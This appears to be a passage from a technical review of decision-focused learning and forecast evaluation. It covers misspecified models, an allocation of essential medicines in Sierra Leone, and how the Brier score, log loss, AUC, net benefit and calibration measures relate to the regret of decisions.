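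With a misspecified model, the order reverses. The regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero, while the other two methods can retain some regret however much data they get. Decision-focused training retains no more regret than ordinary fitting, because in the long run it finds the model in the family whose decisions have the lowest expected cost. The two can also have equal regret. With linear costs, for example, only the predicted mean affects the decision, so a model with the right mean still leads to the best decision even if its noise distribution is wrong.

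Elmachtoub and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data. In one test, a seller ordered five products, and demand for product $j$ was normal with mean $3j$ and standard deviation 1. The correct model used the true standard deviations and had one number to estimate from the data, which set all the means. The wrong model used standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With only 10 to 50 observations, the three methods already ranked as the theorems predict for large samples. When they moved the assumed standard deviations in steps from the right values to the wrong ones, the ranking gradually reversed. A simulated portfolio problem showed the same pattern.

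Sample average approximation does better whenever the model is wrong, but it fails once decisions depend on features. If no two past days had exactly the same weather and traffic, the method can pick the best action for each of those days in hindsight, but it can't recommend one for tomorrow. The theorem for correct models usually doesn't apply to large neural networks, because it assumes a single true set of parameters, and in a large network many settings of the parameters usually give the same predictions.

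### Routes and other linear problems

For linear costs, the gap can be larger. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) begins with a problem that can be solved by hand. An action $z$ between $-1$ and 1 costs $zY$. A feature $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from $-1$ to 1, and for a given $x$, $Y$ has mean $x$ and variance 1. The best action is therefore $-1$ when $x$ is positive and 1 when it is negative. The model predicts that the mean of $Y$ is $x-\theta$, and the true value of $\theta$ is 0. A model with the wrong $\theta$ switches actions at $x=\theta$ instead of $x=0$, which gives an average regret of $\theta^2/2$.

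Least squares estimates $\theta$ as the average of $x$ minus the average of $Y$, and its expected regret is exactly $1/(2n)$. The regret of decision-focused training is hard to calculate, so Hu and colleagues simulated it 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. The regret fell roughly as $n^{-2/3}$. Eight times as much data therefore cuts the regret to an eighth with least squares, but only to about a quarter with decision-focused training.

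The version without noise shows why. Suppose the only example is $x=0.6$ with $Y=0.6$. Least squares gives $\theta=0$. Under the decision loss, every $\theta$ below 0.6 fits equally well, because all of these values lead to the same action in this example. More examples narrow the range, but any two values of $\theta$ between neighboring values of $x$ in the data still have the same decision loss. The size of $Y$ is enough to determine $\theta$, but the decision loss uses it only to set the penalty for choosing the wrong action.

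Hu and colleagues then prove a general version for linear costs and a correct model. In the worst case, both methods have regret that falls as $n^{-1/2}$, which would suggest that the choice doesn't matter. But the worst case involves a great many near-ties, in which the best plan is barely better than the next one. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference in expected cost between the best plan and the next best, and suppose that the chance of a near-tie, $0<\Delta(x)\le\delta$, is at most proportional to $\delta^\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the guarantees become

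$$\text{decision-focused: } n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}},\qquad \text{least squares: } n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, these are the rates in the small example, $n^{-2/3}$ and $n^{-1}$. With $\alpha=2$, they are $n^{-3/4}$ and $n^{-3/2}$. Hu and colleagues show that the slower rate is the best possible for any method that assumes only that the right decision rule is among its candidates. Least squares does better because it also assumes that the family contains the true costs.

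They also ran a test in which they could make the model wrong. The task was to find the cheapest path across a 5-by-5 grid with 40 road segments. The average cost of each segment was a fifth-degree polynomial in five features. They trained three kinds of model, each with least squares and with SPO+, on 50 to 1,000 examples:

| Model | Which training led to lower regret |
| --- | --- |
| Linear in the 31 polynomial terms that make up the true costs | Least squares |
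| Linear in the five features only, and so misspecified | SPO+, though its regret was still high |
| Kernel regression, which can bend to fit almost any smooth curve | Least squares, with regret close to that of the correct model |

The kernel regression result is the most relevant to practitioners, since nobody knows the right polynomial in advance. The kernel model can't represent the true function exactly either, but it can approximate it more closely as data accumulate, and that was enough for least squares to beat SPO+. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because solving the SPO+ problem exactly for the kernel model was so slow that Hu and colleagues switched to stochastic gradient descent, an approximate method, above 500 examples. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from incomplete training. SPO+ is also only a stand-in for regret. Still, a developer who chose SPO+ because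 the linear model did badly could have gained more by switching to a more flexible model and keeping squared error.

The consistency theorem for SPO+ requires a correct model, but Hu and colleagues expect ordinary fitting to do better whenever the model is correct. The argument for using SPO+ therefore depends on cases where the model is misspecified.

### Models that are nearly right

Almost every real model is slightly wrong. Taken literally, the 2023 theorems imply that ordinary fitting leads to better decisions than training on decisions when the model is perfect, but to worse ones, given enough data, when the model is even slightly wrong in a way that affects the decision. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) calls this abrupt change a gap between the theory and its practical use, and analyzes the cases between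 a perfect model and a badly wrong one.

Regret can be split into a part that never goes away, a part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and a part that shrinks as $1/n$. The permanent part is never larger for decision-focused training than for ordinary fitting. The $1/\sqrt n$ part is zero for decision-focused training but generally not for ordinary fitting.

The shopkeeper who wrongly assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 has both disadvantages. An order of 63.5 permanently costs 2.65 a day more than the best order. The cost curve is also sloped at that point, so ordering one unit more or less changes the cost noticeably. With 100 days of records, chance typically moves the order by about 2.9 units, which raises or lowers the regret by about 1.3. The target in decision-focused training is 75, the bottom of the cost curve, where an error of a few units costs very little.

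When the model is nearly right, the part of the regret that shrinks as $1/n$ can favor ordinary fitting, because ordinary fitting's estimates vary less. Suppose the shopkeeper assumes the true standard deviation of demand, 28.9, and gets only the shape wrong. The permanent regret of ordinary fitting is then about 0.6, and decision-focused training needs roughly 34 days of records to catch up. With the assumed standard deviation of 20, it needs about eight days, though this figure is rough because the formulas are for large samples. A developer with little data and a decent model may therefore be better off with ordinary fitting, even though the model is wrong.

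Elmachtoub and colleagues find that ordinary fitting has an advantage over decision-focused training when the model is nearly correct, mainly because it is less likely to lead to very large regret. They consider this advantage small in general. When the model is clearly wrong, decision-focused training does better on the parts of regret that matter most.

The 2023 paper warns against relying on a richer model to avoid the problem when samples are small. A model rich enough to contain the truth may have too many parameters to estimate accurately from the data, and a smaller, wrong model can then lead to better decisions.

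The choice of training method also depends on practical considerations other than rates. Ordinary fitting works with any off-the-shelf prediction method, and people can inspect and reuse its predictions. If a road closes, the planner can put the same predicted travel times into the new problem. But a hospital or public agency may want a model simple enough for its staff to follow, such as a tree with three or four questions. Such a model is almost certainly misspecified, so Hu and colleagues recommend decision-focused training for it. They also expect decision-focused training to be more practical for many nonlinear problems, where ordinary fitting has to estimate a whole probability distribution instead of a mean.

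A developer can test directly how wrong a particular model is by training it once for accuracy and once for decisions, then comparing the regret of the two versions on held-out data. Mandi and colleagues have published code and data for eleven decision-focused methods on seven problems, which makes this comparison easier to set up.

### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

Simulations can show which training loss performs better under known conditions, but not whether the difference matters in practice. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with decision-focused training that a national government adopted.

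Sierra Leone has provided free medical care to pregnant women and children under five since 2010. International organizations donate most of the medicines, and the National Medical Supplies Agency distributes them once a quarter. The agency used to divide each product among 16 districts, which divided their shares among local facilities. A spreadsheet estimated demand as the average of the previous three months, so it missed seasonal changes such as the rise in malaria during the rains. According to agency officials, about 42% of facility requests went unfilled on average. Some clinics ran out of a medicine while others had more than they could use.

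The new system predicts demand for each product at each facility and then divides the central stock. If facility $i$ has uncertain demand $D_i$, stock on hand $s_i$ and a new allocation $a_i$, the solver chooses allocations that minimize expected unmet demand,

$$\mathbb E\sum_i\max(D_i-a_i-s_i,\,0),$$

with a total no larger than the available stock. To handle the uncertainty, it draws many possible levels of demand from the forecast and minimizes the average shortage over them.

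Forecast quality matters most when supply is close to total need. With plenty of stock, every facility could have more than enough, and with very little, most would run out under any plan. Chung and colleagues found that supply was often about equal to need, so an extra box at one clinic could easily leave another a box short.

Data were scarce. For the first allocation, the system had at most 37 monthly records for each product at each facility, and many were missing or unreliable. Chung and colleagues dealt with this in several ways:

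- They pooled facilities and products, training one random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) for medicines and another for medical supplies. A seasonal pattern at clinics with good records could then improve forecasts for clinics with poor ones.
- They left out months in which a facility ran out of a product, because consumption in those months understates demand.
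- They added artificial examples based on the estimated number of women and children living near each facility. These keep the forecasts reasonable in poor areas, where missing records are more common.
- They trained the model with extra weight on facilities that were likely to be short of stock.

The extra weight makes the training decision-focused. If a clinic has 200 doses and will need about 100, it makes no difference whether the forecast is 80 or 130. At a clinic with 20 doses, the same error could leave patients without medicine. The approach resembles the reweighting methods described earlier, but Chung and colleagues developed their own because the existing methods were too slow at this scale or didn't fit the rest of the system.

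In May 2023, the system went into use in five districts that the government had selected by a randomized schedule. The agency had already fixed the amounts of stock for the other 11 districts, so the system could not improve its results by taking from them. Planners could override its advice but mostly followed it. The evaluation covers 312 facilities in the five districts and 746 in the others, from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023.

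Nobody records the patients who leave without medicine, so Chung and colleagues measured consumption instead. For a given level of demand, higher consumption means less unmet demand, as long as facilities don't hand out medicine that patients don't need. Using a method called synthetic difference-in-differences, the researchers compared the change in the five districts with the change in a weighted mix of control facilities that had followed a similar trend beforehand. Consumption was 19% higher than expected from this comparison.

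Other methods gave similar estimates:

| Comparison | Estimated increase in consumption |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted mix of control facilities (main analysis) | 19% |
| All control facilities, without weights | 21% |
| Nearby facilities on opposite sides of a district border | 21% |
| 25 products that the agency still allocated by other methods | 18% |
| Main analysis with missing records filled in, by three methods | 15%, 21% and 27% |

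The comparison with other products is a useful check because it doesn't rely on differences between districts. It also includes the national rollout that began in the third quarter of 2023.

The government randomized districts, and five is a small number, so chance differences between districts could affect the 19% estimate more than one would expect with 1,058 facilities. The main estimate is about two and a half times its standard error, which is significant at the 5% level but not overwhelming. The researchers measured the outcome as a standardized score so they could average products that facilities use in very different quantities. The 19% appears to compare the gain with the expected level of that score, in which case it doesn't mean exactly 19% more doses.

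The gains were larger at big facilities such as hospitals (36%) and at facilities that had run out of something before (32%). Smaller facilities had no significant gain. Chung and colleagues suggest that some of these lack the staff or equipment to use more medicine, and they found one health post closed two days in a row.

The number of stockouts didn't fall significantly, but the system wasn't built to minimize stockouts. The easiest way to do that would be to send nothing to a few of the busiest hospitals and fill the shelves everywhere else, which would leave many patients untreated. A decision loss based on stockouts would have favored that plan, so anyone who trains on decisions still has to choose which outcome the loss should measure.

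The system now covers an estimated 2 million women and children, for a server fee of $30 a month. But the deployment is weak evidence about training losses, because decision-focused training was only one of several changes. The treated districts also got a new forecasting model, cleaner data, population estimates, and a solver that allocates directly to facilities, while the control districts kept the old procedure. Any of these changes could account for much of the 19%. One of them was more accurate forecasting, since the random forest had a lower squared error than the three-month average on the products that Chung and colleagues tested.

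Before the launch, Chung and colleagues tested the training method itself on historical data and found that their decision-focused method did better than existing approaches. That test isolates the method better than the field trial does, but it computes unmet demand from old records and doesn't observe patients. Theory doesn't settle whether the method helps here either. A forecast built from 37 patchy months is surely misspecified, which favors training on decisions, but the theorems supporting such training mostly concern large samples. To measure the effect of the training loss in the field, the agency would have to give some districts the same system trained on squared error.

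## Accuracy scores as averages over many possible decisions

To calculate regret, an evaluator has to name a decision, such as which road to take or how to divide a stock of medicine. Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss can be calculated without naming one. But for yes/no outcomes, each of these scores reflects the regret of people who act on the predictions, for some particular mix of harms from false positives and false negatives. An evaluator who picks one of these scores therefore also picks a set of decisions, perhaps without realizing it.

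### The cost threshold

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who is ill with probability $p$. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave an ill patient untreated than to treat that patient. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to treat a healthy patient than to leave that patient alone. Treatment avoids a miss with probability $p$ and causes a false alarm with probability $1-p$, so it is worthwhile when

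$$pM>(1-p)F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>c=\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The cutoff $c$ is the cost threshold. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) derives it from the costs of all four outcomes (ill or healthy, treated or not) and finds that it depends only on the two differences, $F$ and $M$. If an untreated infection is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. The formula applies to any choice between acting and not acting, including a language model's choice between answering and abstaining.

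Two people with the same predicted risk can have different thresholds. In a hypothetical example from Zhu and colleagues, a young cancer patient should have aggressive surgery if the risk of progression is above 10%, but an older patient only if it is above 20%. The younger patient's threshold is lower because successful surgery gives them more years of life. At a predicted risk of 15%, only the younger patient should have the operation.

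Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so one can rescale them to make a false alarm cost $c$ and a miss cost $1-c$. Correct decisions cost nothing. The average regret per case is then

$$R(c)=c\times(\text{share of false alarms})+(1-c)\times(\text{share of misses}).$$

### Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss

In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. Rule A flags 80 ill patients and 200 healthy ones for treatment. Rule B flags 60 ill patients and 40 healthy ones. Rule A classifies 780 patients correctly, an accuracy of 78%, while Rule B classifies 920 correctly, an accuracy of 92%.

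When the two errors are equally bad, $c=\tfrac12$ and the regret is half the share of wrong decisions, so accuracy is $1-2R(\tfrac12)$. Accuracy therefore ranks rules correctly for a doctor who thinks an unnecessary treatment is exactly as bad as a missed illness. That doctor would do better to flag nobody, which is 90% accurate, than to use Rule A. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that using accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

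*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) gives a second interpretation of accuracy. Suppose doctors' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but they must all follow the same flags. A rule's regret is a straight line in $c$, so its average over all thresholds equals its value at $c=\tfrac12$. Accuracy therefore also ranks rules correctly for a varied group of users who cannot adapt the rule to their own costs.

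A model that outputs probabilities lets each user apply their own threshold. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to an event that then happens. Users with thresholds below $p$ act, and are right. Users with thresholds above $p$ don't act, and each has a regret of $1-c$. If thresholds are spread evenly, the average regret is

$$\int_p^1(1-c)\,dc=\tfrac12(1-p)^2.$$

If the event doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below $p$ are the ones who make a mistake, and the average regret is

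$$\int_0^p c\,dc=\tfrac12p^2.$$

Both results are half the squared error of the forecast. Averaging over cases gives

$$\text{Brier score}=2\int_0^1R(c)\,dc.$$

The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret when every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally. Flores and colleagues state this theorem without the factor of 2, but the proof in their appendix gives twice the average regret. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't need the factor, because they scale the costs of the two errors to add up to 2 instead of 1. The factor never changes which model ranks higher and matters only to someone who reads the score as an actual cost.

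Log loss comes from the same calculation with a different weight on each threshold, $1/\big(c(1-c)\big)$. For an event that happens, the weighted regret is

$$\int_p^1\frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=\int_p^1\frac{dc}{c}=-\log p,$$

and for an event that doesn't happen it is $-\log(1-p)$. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 1%. Thresholds between 1% and 10% together get slightly more weight than those between 10% and 50%, whereas the Brier score gives the wider range more than four times as much. Log loss therefore suits users for whom one kind of error is far worse than the other, such as people deciding whether to evacuate.

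Shuford, Albert and Massengill first wrote proper scoring rules as integrals of this kind in 1966. Flores and colleagues credit Savage (1971) with interpreting the variable of integration as a rate of substitution, and Schervish (1989) with recognizing that the integral runs over yes/no decisions with different cost ratios. In the general result, now named after Schervish, any proper score that is zero for a perfect prediction is a weighted average of $R(c)$, and choosing the score means choosing the weights. Regret at a single threshold is a proper score with all the weight at that threshold. But it isn't strictly proper, because it is the same for different forecasts that lead to the same action. For a user with a threshold of 5%, for example, forecasts of 6% and 90% get the same score.

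The squared error of a predicted quantity can be interpreted similarly, which helps explain the ranking of the two travel-time models at the start. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that any score suited to forecasts of a mean is a weighted sum of losses from simple choices, each with its own cutoff. For the driver, the cutoff is the time that route A takes. If A takes $\theta$ minutes, a wrong prediction $\hat c$ for B leads to the wrong road only when $\theta$ lies between $\hat c$ and the true time $c$, and the driver then loses $|c-\theta|$ minutes. Summing these losses over every possible $\theta$ gives $\tfrac12(\hat c-c)^2$. Squared error thus ranks models by the total time lost across a population of drivers whose alternative roads take every possible time. Model 2's three-minute errors would mislead many of those drivers, but not the one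 whose alternative takes 10 minutes.

### What AUC averages

AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so the link to decisions is less direct. If the model is calibrated and a share $\pi$ of cases are positive, a result due to Hand (2009) gives

$$\text{AUC}=1-\frac{\text{average of }R(c)}{2\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where the average gives each threshold $c$ as much weight as the model's own predictions do. If a model gives most patients a risk of about 3%, its AUC mainly reflects the regret of doctors with thresholds of about 3%. A different model on the same patients would give weight to different doctors. Hand's objection is that the relative cost of a miss should depend on the disease and the treatment, and not on which model someone happens to be testing.

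AUC makes more sense when users cannot decide about each case separately. A hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds fills them from the top of the ranking, so only the order matters. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that AUC also tracks average regret for users who flag a fixed share of cases, with a larger share when misses are more costly. They compare a naive Bayes model, with an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, with a decision tree that has a worse AUC (0.67) but a better Brier score (0.24). Averaged evenly over cost ratios, the losses were:

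| How users choose whom to flag | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone above 0.5, whatever the costs | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Everyone above the user's cost threshold | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| A share of cases that depends on the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases well, but its outputs are poor probabilities, so users who only need a ranking should choose it and users who treat the outputs as probabilities should choose the tree. Users can't work this out from either metric alone. Recalibrating the naive Bayes model, by replacing each output with the observed frequency of positive cases for that output, could make it useful to both groups.

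### Net benefit and decision curves

If an evaluator knows the user's threshold, there is no need for an average. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for this case, called net benefit, which is now common in medical research. It is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, per patient:

$$\text{NB}(c)=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

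Net benefit weights each false alarm by $c/(1-c)$, which equals $F/M$, the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss. At a threshold of 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one true positive. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed much the same measure in 1884, but without dividing by the value of a true positive. Net benefit ranks models in the same order as regret at the same threshold, because $\text{NB}(c)=\pi-R(c)/(1-c)$.

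For the 1,000 patients, the figures are:

| | Accuracy | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | 78% | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| Rule B | 92% | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Flag everyone | 10% | 0.053 | −0.125 |
| Flag nobody | 90% | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.069 is worth as much as finding 69 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, Rule A is the better choice even though it makes almost three times as many errors. Even flagging everyone, which has an accuracy of 10%, is much better at that threshold than flagging nobody.

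Switching from Rule B to Rule A finds 20 more ill patients but adds 160 false alarms, or eight for each extra patient found. The switch is worthwhile if a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below one ninth, or about 11%. A decision curve shows this by plotting net benefit against the threshold, with one curve for each model and one each for treating everyone and treating nobody. Here the best policy is to flag everyone if the threshold is below about 3%, use Rule A from there to 11%, use Rule B from 11% to 60%, and flag nobody above 60%.

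In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) drew such curves for 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 1,403 of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model that used only cholesterol did better than both treating everyone and treating nobody for thresholds between about 15% and 35%. Adding sex, age, body mass index and blood pressure extended the useful range to about 50%. Rousson and Zumbrunn then turned the larger model into a yes/no test with a cutoff of about 31%, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of positive cases found) and specificity (the share of negative cases correctly left alone). The net benefit of this test quickly fell below that of treating everyone or nobody as users' thresholds moved away from 31%. The model's probabilities had been useful to many of these users, but reducing them to a yes/no result removed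 information the users needed.

### The dispute over the Brier score

Medical researchers have used the Brier score to recommend models for clinical use. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue against this in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. Their main example is a dangerous condition that affects 20% of patients and has a fairly harmless treatment, so the probability threshold for treating someone should be low. One available test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Doctors should prefer the more sensitive test, which has a net benefit of 0.169 at a threshold of 5%, against 0.098 for the other. But its Brier score is much worse, at 0.41 against 0.14, if a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%. If these forecasts are replaced with the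 actual frequency of illness after each result, the gap narrows, but the more sensitive test still scores worse, at 0.139 against 0.117.

The same problem arises with forecasts that are too high or too low. Assel and colleagues simulated one model that overestimates risk and one that underestimates it. The overestimating model had the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.154) but more net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148), because overestimating risk does less harm when misses are the main danger. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, discusses a single patient whose true risk is 10%. A forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score (0.10) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125). But a doctor with a threshold of 5% should treat this patient, and would do so only with the forecast of 25%.

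Switching to another general-purpose score doesn't necessarily help. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) makes a similar case against the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that are flagged. In a cancer example, the F1 score was highest for a test with greater specificity, while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive test. Similarly, rule B has a higher F1 score than rule A (0.60 versus 0.42), although A is better at a threshold of 5%.

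The integral for the Brier score explains these reversals. Assel and colleagues' two tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20%. The more sensitive test is better at lower thresholds, but an even average gives four fifths of the weight to thresholds above 20%, which no doctor would use for this condition. Assel and colleagues have used the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, but they object to relying on it to decide which test doctors should use.

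Flores and colleagues accept the objection to averaging over implausible thresholds, but not the conclusion that proper scores have no place in clinical evaluation. Their remedy is to average only over plausible thresholds, from $a$ to $b$. Every user in this range treats a patient whose forecast is above $b$, so one can lower such forecasts to $b$ without changing any decision. Similarly, one can raise forecasts below $a$ to $a$. Let $\tilde p$ be the forecast after this clipping and $\tilde y$ the outcome (0 or 1) after the same clipping. The average regret is then

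$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\Big[\text{mean of }(y-\tilde p)^2-\text{mean of }(y-\tilde y)^2\Big].$$

This is the bounded Brier score, including the factor of 2 that Flores and colleagues again leave out. Computing it takes two ordinary Brier score calculations, one on the clipped forecasts and one on the clipped outcomes.

The choice of range can change which rule scores better. For thresholds between 5% and 10%, Rule A has an average regret of 0.034 and Rule B has 0.040. Extending the range to 20% raises A's regret to 0.043 and leaves B's at 0.040, so B becomes better. A hospital that reports only the bounded score should therefore explain how it chose the bounds. A decision curve would let readers check other ranges.

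Flores and colleagues tested the bounded Brier score on data about breast cancer risk. Doctors may recommend the drug tamoxifen to prevent the disease when a woman's risk is high enough, but published thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had adjusted for a threshold of 2%. The adjusted model had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the best bounded score within the range of published thresholds (0.000545, against 0.000662). Flores and colleagues also repeated the analysis by Assel and colleagues and found that the bounded Brier score ranked the tests in much the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold.

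An evaluator could also average net benefit over the range, but this may give a different answer. For thresholds between 2% and 20%, Rule A has very slightly lower average regret, while Rule B has very slightly higher average net benefit. The results differ because the two averages compare users differently. Net benefit counts one correctly treated patient as worth the same to every user. Flores and colleagues use a cost model in which the harm of an untreated illness is the same for everyone, but people differ in how much they mind the treatment. They argue that this model describes screening for prostate cancer better, since patients may agree on the value of survival and disagree about living with side effects.

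Thresholds within the plausible range may not be equally common either. Zhu and colleagues replace the even weights with a curve that peaks where most patients' thresholds are thought to lie, for example at one eighth if a miss is usually about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues reply that doctors can name the lowest and highest sensible thresholds more easily than they can describe the spread between them. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, estimate the spread from past decisions. If a surgeon operated on a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the surgeon's threshold was at most 30%. In simulations where one model was better, their weighted measure detected the difference 53% of the time, against 31% for comparing the curves threshold by threshold. But the simulated surgeons always decided by comparing the predicted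 risk with a threshold, while real surgeons may have acted on things the model left out, which would distort the estimated spread.

So both sides agree on the arithmetic. If doctors know the threshold, they should use net benefit. If they know only a range, they can read a decision curve or average over the range. Hoessly recommends reporting the Brier score with measures of calibration and clinical usefulness. No score can determine whose losses should set the threshold, for instance the patient's or the hospital's.

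Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health), and record which metrics they used for yes/no classifiers. More than half of the relevant papers at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy, while AUC was the most common metric at CHIL. Fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss. Researchers who propose a general method often can't know how much harm each kind of error will cause its future users, which is a reason to report a score that covers many thresholds. Accuracy covers only one, unless the users are stuck with a fixed cutoff.

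### When one model is better for every decision

The choice of weights doesn't matter if one model has lower regret at every threshold. Every proper score is an average of $R(c)$ with non-negative weights, so that model also has the better value of every proper score. It is also the better choice for users with more than two options. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that the loss of anyone who picks the best action for a stated probability is a proper score, however many actions there are.

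Ehm and colleagues call this relationship forecast dominance. To check for it, they plot each model's average regret against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If the curves never cross, the lower one belongs to the dominant model. They add confidence bands to the difference between the curves because the data are only a sample.

The statistician David Blackwell answered a related question in the early 1950s, which was when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. By Blackwell's theorem, source X is at least as useful as source Y in this sense exactly when someone who sees only X could imitate Y by adding random noise.

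Suppose a clerk loses half of Rule B's flags at random, leaving 30 ill patients and 20 healthy ones flagged. The result is Rule B with added noise, so no doctor could do better with it than with Rule B, however they weigh missed illness against false alarms. Rules A and B can't be ranked this way, because neither is a noisy version of the other. Someone who sees only A's flags could match B's 60 ill patients by discarding a quarter of the flags at random, but this would leave 150 healthy patients flagged, compared with B's 40. Someone who sees only B's flags could match A's 80 ill patients by flagging half of the remaining patients at random, but this would add 430 false alarms, when A has only 160 more than B. Each rule contains information that the other lacks, so each is better for some doctors.

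Blackwell's theorem assumes that users know how to interpret the information, whereas forecast dominance assumes that they take forecasts at face value, so the two can rank forecasters differently. In one of Ehm and colleagues' examples, the outcome is a signal $\mu$ plus random noise, and $\mu$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. One forecaster always predicts the long-run average, 0, and another knows $\mu$ but reports $-\mu$ by mistake. Anyone who discovered the mistake could flip the sign and recover $\mu$, so the second forecaster is more useful in Blackwell's sense. But for people who act on the forecasts as given, the constant prediction of 0 dominates.

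The two kinds of ranking agree when forecasters make the best possible use of what they know. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that, between two such forecasters, the one who has all of the other's information and more does at least as well on every proper score. But real forecasters rarely use their information perfectly, and competing models often draw on different data. Different proper scores can then rank them differently, so someone has to choose how much weight each possible decision gets.

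### Guarantees for many users at once

A weather service can't ask all its users for their costs, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that a good Brier score doesn't protect every user. In their example, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second always says 0% or 100%, is right 80% of the time, and has a better Brier score of 0.20.

Suppose a user bets on the weather every day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it stays dry. A bet on dry weather wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. Betting on rain is best whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. A user who follows the first forecaster therefore always bets on rain and earns an average of 0.4 a day, while one who follows the second bets on dry weather half the time and earns only 0.3. The second user earns less because the second forecaster is overconfident.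 It rains on 20% of the days when that forecaster predicts a 0% chance. If the forecaster had predicted 20% on those days, the user would have bet on rain and earned an average of 0.4.

Calibration prevents this kind of harm. To measure calibration error, one takes each probability that the forecaster used, finds the gap between it and how often the event really happened, multiplies by the number of times the forecaster used it, and adds up the results. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, following the forecasts can never cost the user more than four times this error in total, compared with following a constant forecast of the overall frequency. (In this literature, "regret" is usually a comparison with a simple alternative like this one, and not with full knowledge.)

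Calibration is sufficient for this guarantee but not necessary. U-calibration error measures the harm directly, as the most that any user with bounded payoffs would have gained by switching to the constant forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method that keeps its expected value roughly proportional to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ yes/no forecasts, even if an adversary has chosen all the outcomes in advance, so the harm per forecast shrinks towards zero. Calibration is slower to achieve, because in the worst case calibration error grows at least as fast as $T^{0.528}$ whatever the method.

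Hu and Wu set a stricter standard in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). Their measure, calibration decision loss, compares the user with someone who sees the same forecasts but may respond to each one differently. In the betting example, betting on rain whenever the second forecaster says 0% would raise the user's earnings by 0.1 a day. Calibration decision loss is the largest such gain across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, as *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains. According to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026), Hu and Wu found a method for yes/no outcomes that keeps the worst-case total proportional to $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is almost the same rate as for U-calibration.

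These guarantees protect users from misleading forecasts, but they don't make the forecasts informative. A forecaster who gives each of the 1,000 patients a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated and has no U-calibration error or calibration decision loss. A doctor with a threshold of 20% who followed these forecasts would treat nobody and miss Rule B's net benefit of 0.05. An evaluator who wants useful forecasts has to compare them with something better than a constant.

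Decision calibration is a more limited requirement that can help with such comparisons. For a chosen set of decisions, it requires the average prediction to match the average outcome among the cases in which a user takes the same action. For a doctor with a threshold of 5%, this means checking only two groups, the patients the doctor treats and those the doctor doesn't. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) combines it with a similar check on the groups that competing policies would treat differently. If both hold approximately and losses are linear in the outcome, no user facing one of the chosen decisions could gain much by following one of those policies instead of the forecasts. The policies can use data such as age or test results, so a constant forecast would usually fail the combined check.

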